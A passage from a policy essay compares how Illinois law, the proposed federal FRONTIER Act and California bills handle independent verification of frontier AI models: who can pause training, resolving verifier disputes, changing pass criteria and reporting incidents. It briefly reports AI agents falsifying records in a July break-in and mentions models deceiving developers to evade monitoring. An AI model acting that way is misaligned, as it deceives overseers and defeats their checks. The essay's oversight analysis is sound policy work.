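The timetable starts when the IVO makes its decision, not when an alarm is raised. An IVO could spend weeks investigating before day 0, and the timetable does not require anyone to stop using the model during that time. The developer and verifier should therefore agree in advance who receives an alarm immediately. A sensible list would include the engineer on duty, the head of safety and a member of the board committee, so that no single manager can withhold it.

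#### Who can stop the work

Under the Illinois law, no verifier or official can order a developer to stop training or withdraw a model. The attorney general can only seek a fine afterwards. The auditor must assess whether the company has made senior staff responsible for its controls and given them the power to carry out that responsibility, but the company chooses those staff and decides whether they can halt a training run.

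*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes the IVO model, compares three proposals from May and June 2026. An earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's lead sponsors would have let attorneys general ask a court to act. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter deployment of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI proposed an advisory role for the government.

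The July bill added a direct power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue a suspension order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it based on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

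Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so the government would also be setting an exit criterion. But the burden of proof would shift from the developer to the government. Under the coding agent's criterion, training stays paused until the developer shows that the rate is low, whereas an emergency order lapses unless the Secretary can show that the danger remains. This protects companies from an indefinite ban based on weak evidence, but the pause could also end because a government short of expert staff had not finished its analysis.

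Nine harmful runs in 600 would probably not amount to an imminent catastrophe, and for less serious failures the bill lets the IVO only recommend changes. The developer must reply, but section 5 of the bill, which governs IVOs, does not require it to accept the recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some of them compulsory. If the exit criterion were part of the published framework, resuming training without meeting it would break the duty to follow that framework, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million a day.

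For most failures, the company's own rules determine whether work stops. An effective rule would let the engineer on duty stop a run without permission, but allow only a more senior person outside the team that owns the run to restart it. Stopping needs to be easy because losing some computing time to a false alarm is less harmful than the break-in that a missed warning might allow.

#### When verifiers disagree

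None of the laws or bills contains a rule for combining two verifiers' results. If the Under Secretary ordered a second assessment and it contradicted the first, the FRONTIER Act would leave officials to decide which to believe. The developer would have a strong incentive to cite the more favourable one.

The developer and its verifiers therefore need to agree in their contract how the verdict will be decided. Suppose one verifier finds four harmful runs in 600 and another finds 11. The contract might keep training paused and give the verifiers 14 days to explain the gap by exchanging transcripts and swapping components. If they cannot explain it, a third verifier named in advance would run 600 fresh tasks, and the contract would specify whether to pool all three results. The developer should not choose the third verifier after the dispute has begun, because it would then know which result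 it needs and could pick a verifier likely to produce it.

#### Changing the criterion

After nine harmful runs, the company could raise its limit from 2% to 3%, and the same result would pass. The Illinois law would not prevent this. It gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, so the company could change the limit, resume training and tell the public almost a month later. The FRONTIER Act allows the same 30 days for the justification. An IVO might object to the new limit, but the company would not need its consent. If the limit appears only in an internal plan, neither text requires the company to publish the change.

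Allowing unlimited retests has a similar effect. A model with a true rate of exactly 2% passes a 600-run test about 4.4% of the time, but if the developer can run the test five times and count any pass, the chance rises to about 20%.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to amend a criterion, for example when graders have marked harmless file deletions as harmful. A fair procedure would apply the amendment only to tests that have not yet begun, have the verifier record its agreement or objection, and publish both versions before work resumes. If the graders were wrong, the verifier can keep the original limit and regrade the saved transcripts.

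#### When regulators and the public learn of it

Illinois requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a failed exit criterion or pinned test does not by itself count as one. Most of the definitions require serious harm. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

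July's break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reportable under the Illinois rule, since nobody has reported injuries. The agents did falsify some records, but OpenAI could have argued that the cases were too small to show a greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control, so the same event would probably have been reportable under it. This rule is better because regulators learn most from failures that happen not to hurt anyone.

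Without an incident report, the public may not learn that a company has ignored its criterion until the yearly audit. A large developer in Illinois must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the state keeps it confidential. If a company ignores its criterion the day after one audit ends, the next report might appear 13 months later or more. The FRONTIER Act would shorten the wait to about seven months, because the IVO reports every six months and the developer has 30 days to publish. The bill would require the developer to publish only these regular reports, not the urgent ones in the timetable above.

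A company may be legally allowed to keep quiet about a failed check, but not to claim that it passed. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Verifiers can make this rule more useful by getting the company to state publicly, before the test, what result would count as a pass.

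### Objections to compulsory verification

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* acknowledges drawbacks including cost, security risks and damage to reputation, but argues that companies can reduce them by borrowing practices from other industries. For the largest developers, the fees should be small. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about 27.5 person-weeks, which would cost roughly $210,000 at $400,000 per specialist per year. Checking ten questions of that size would cost about $2.1 million, less than 1% of the roughly $333 million a year that a developer just meeting the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold spends on AI. Release delays and the time engineers spend answering verifiers' questions could each cost much more.

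False assurance is a more serious problem. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because auditors lack objective standards. She warned that registering auditors without such standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, called it "a good first step" and said businesses could not work without audited accounts.

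Bennett has a point, since a register mostly shows customers who an auditor is, not whether its tests are any good. California must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but few people who see "registered AI auditor" in an advertisement will read that notice. The final law does include rules on competence and independence, and it starts in 2029, not in 2027 as earlier versions proposed. The state could use the extra time to develop proficiency tests for auditors.

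Fathom says IVOs should guard against false assurance by testing models with their own tools instead of auditing paperwork. That would be an improvement, but the FRONTIER Act does not clearly require it. The bill gives IVOs access to systems and makes them submit their proposed benchmarks and methods for approval, but an assessment is formally a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation. The licensing rules should require IVOs to run their own tests.

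Some critics worry that companies will use verification to shield themselves from liability. Fathom presents "legal clarity" as one of the rewards for companies that volunteer for verification, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The final version of SB 813 gives companies only modest protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the company had an audit, but the audit does not decide the case. This seems fair, because a careful audit is some evidence that the company took care.

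The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers much more. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless IVO would owe nothing. In the bill's defence, few organisations could afford to verify frontier models if one disaster could bankrupt them. An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the harm might already have happened by the time the government revoked the licence. Capped liability for negligence, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave verifiers with some money at stake.

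The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier AI developers. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as those in Illinois, New York and California. Companies would have a single set of rules, but states could not add a second check if the federal scheme proved weak.

The last objection is that lawmakers will fix standards before anyone knows how to measure the risks. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that it avoids this. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to judge a developer's framework instead of "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom adds that competing IVOs would be free to improve their methods. This is a good answer on methods, but flexibility also leaves room for leniency, and lenient IVOs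 will attract more clients when developers choose their own. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting a common limit for each kind of claim and reviewing it every year. IVOs would still compete on how well they measure against that limit, so their methods could keep improving.
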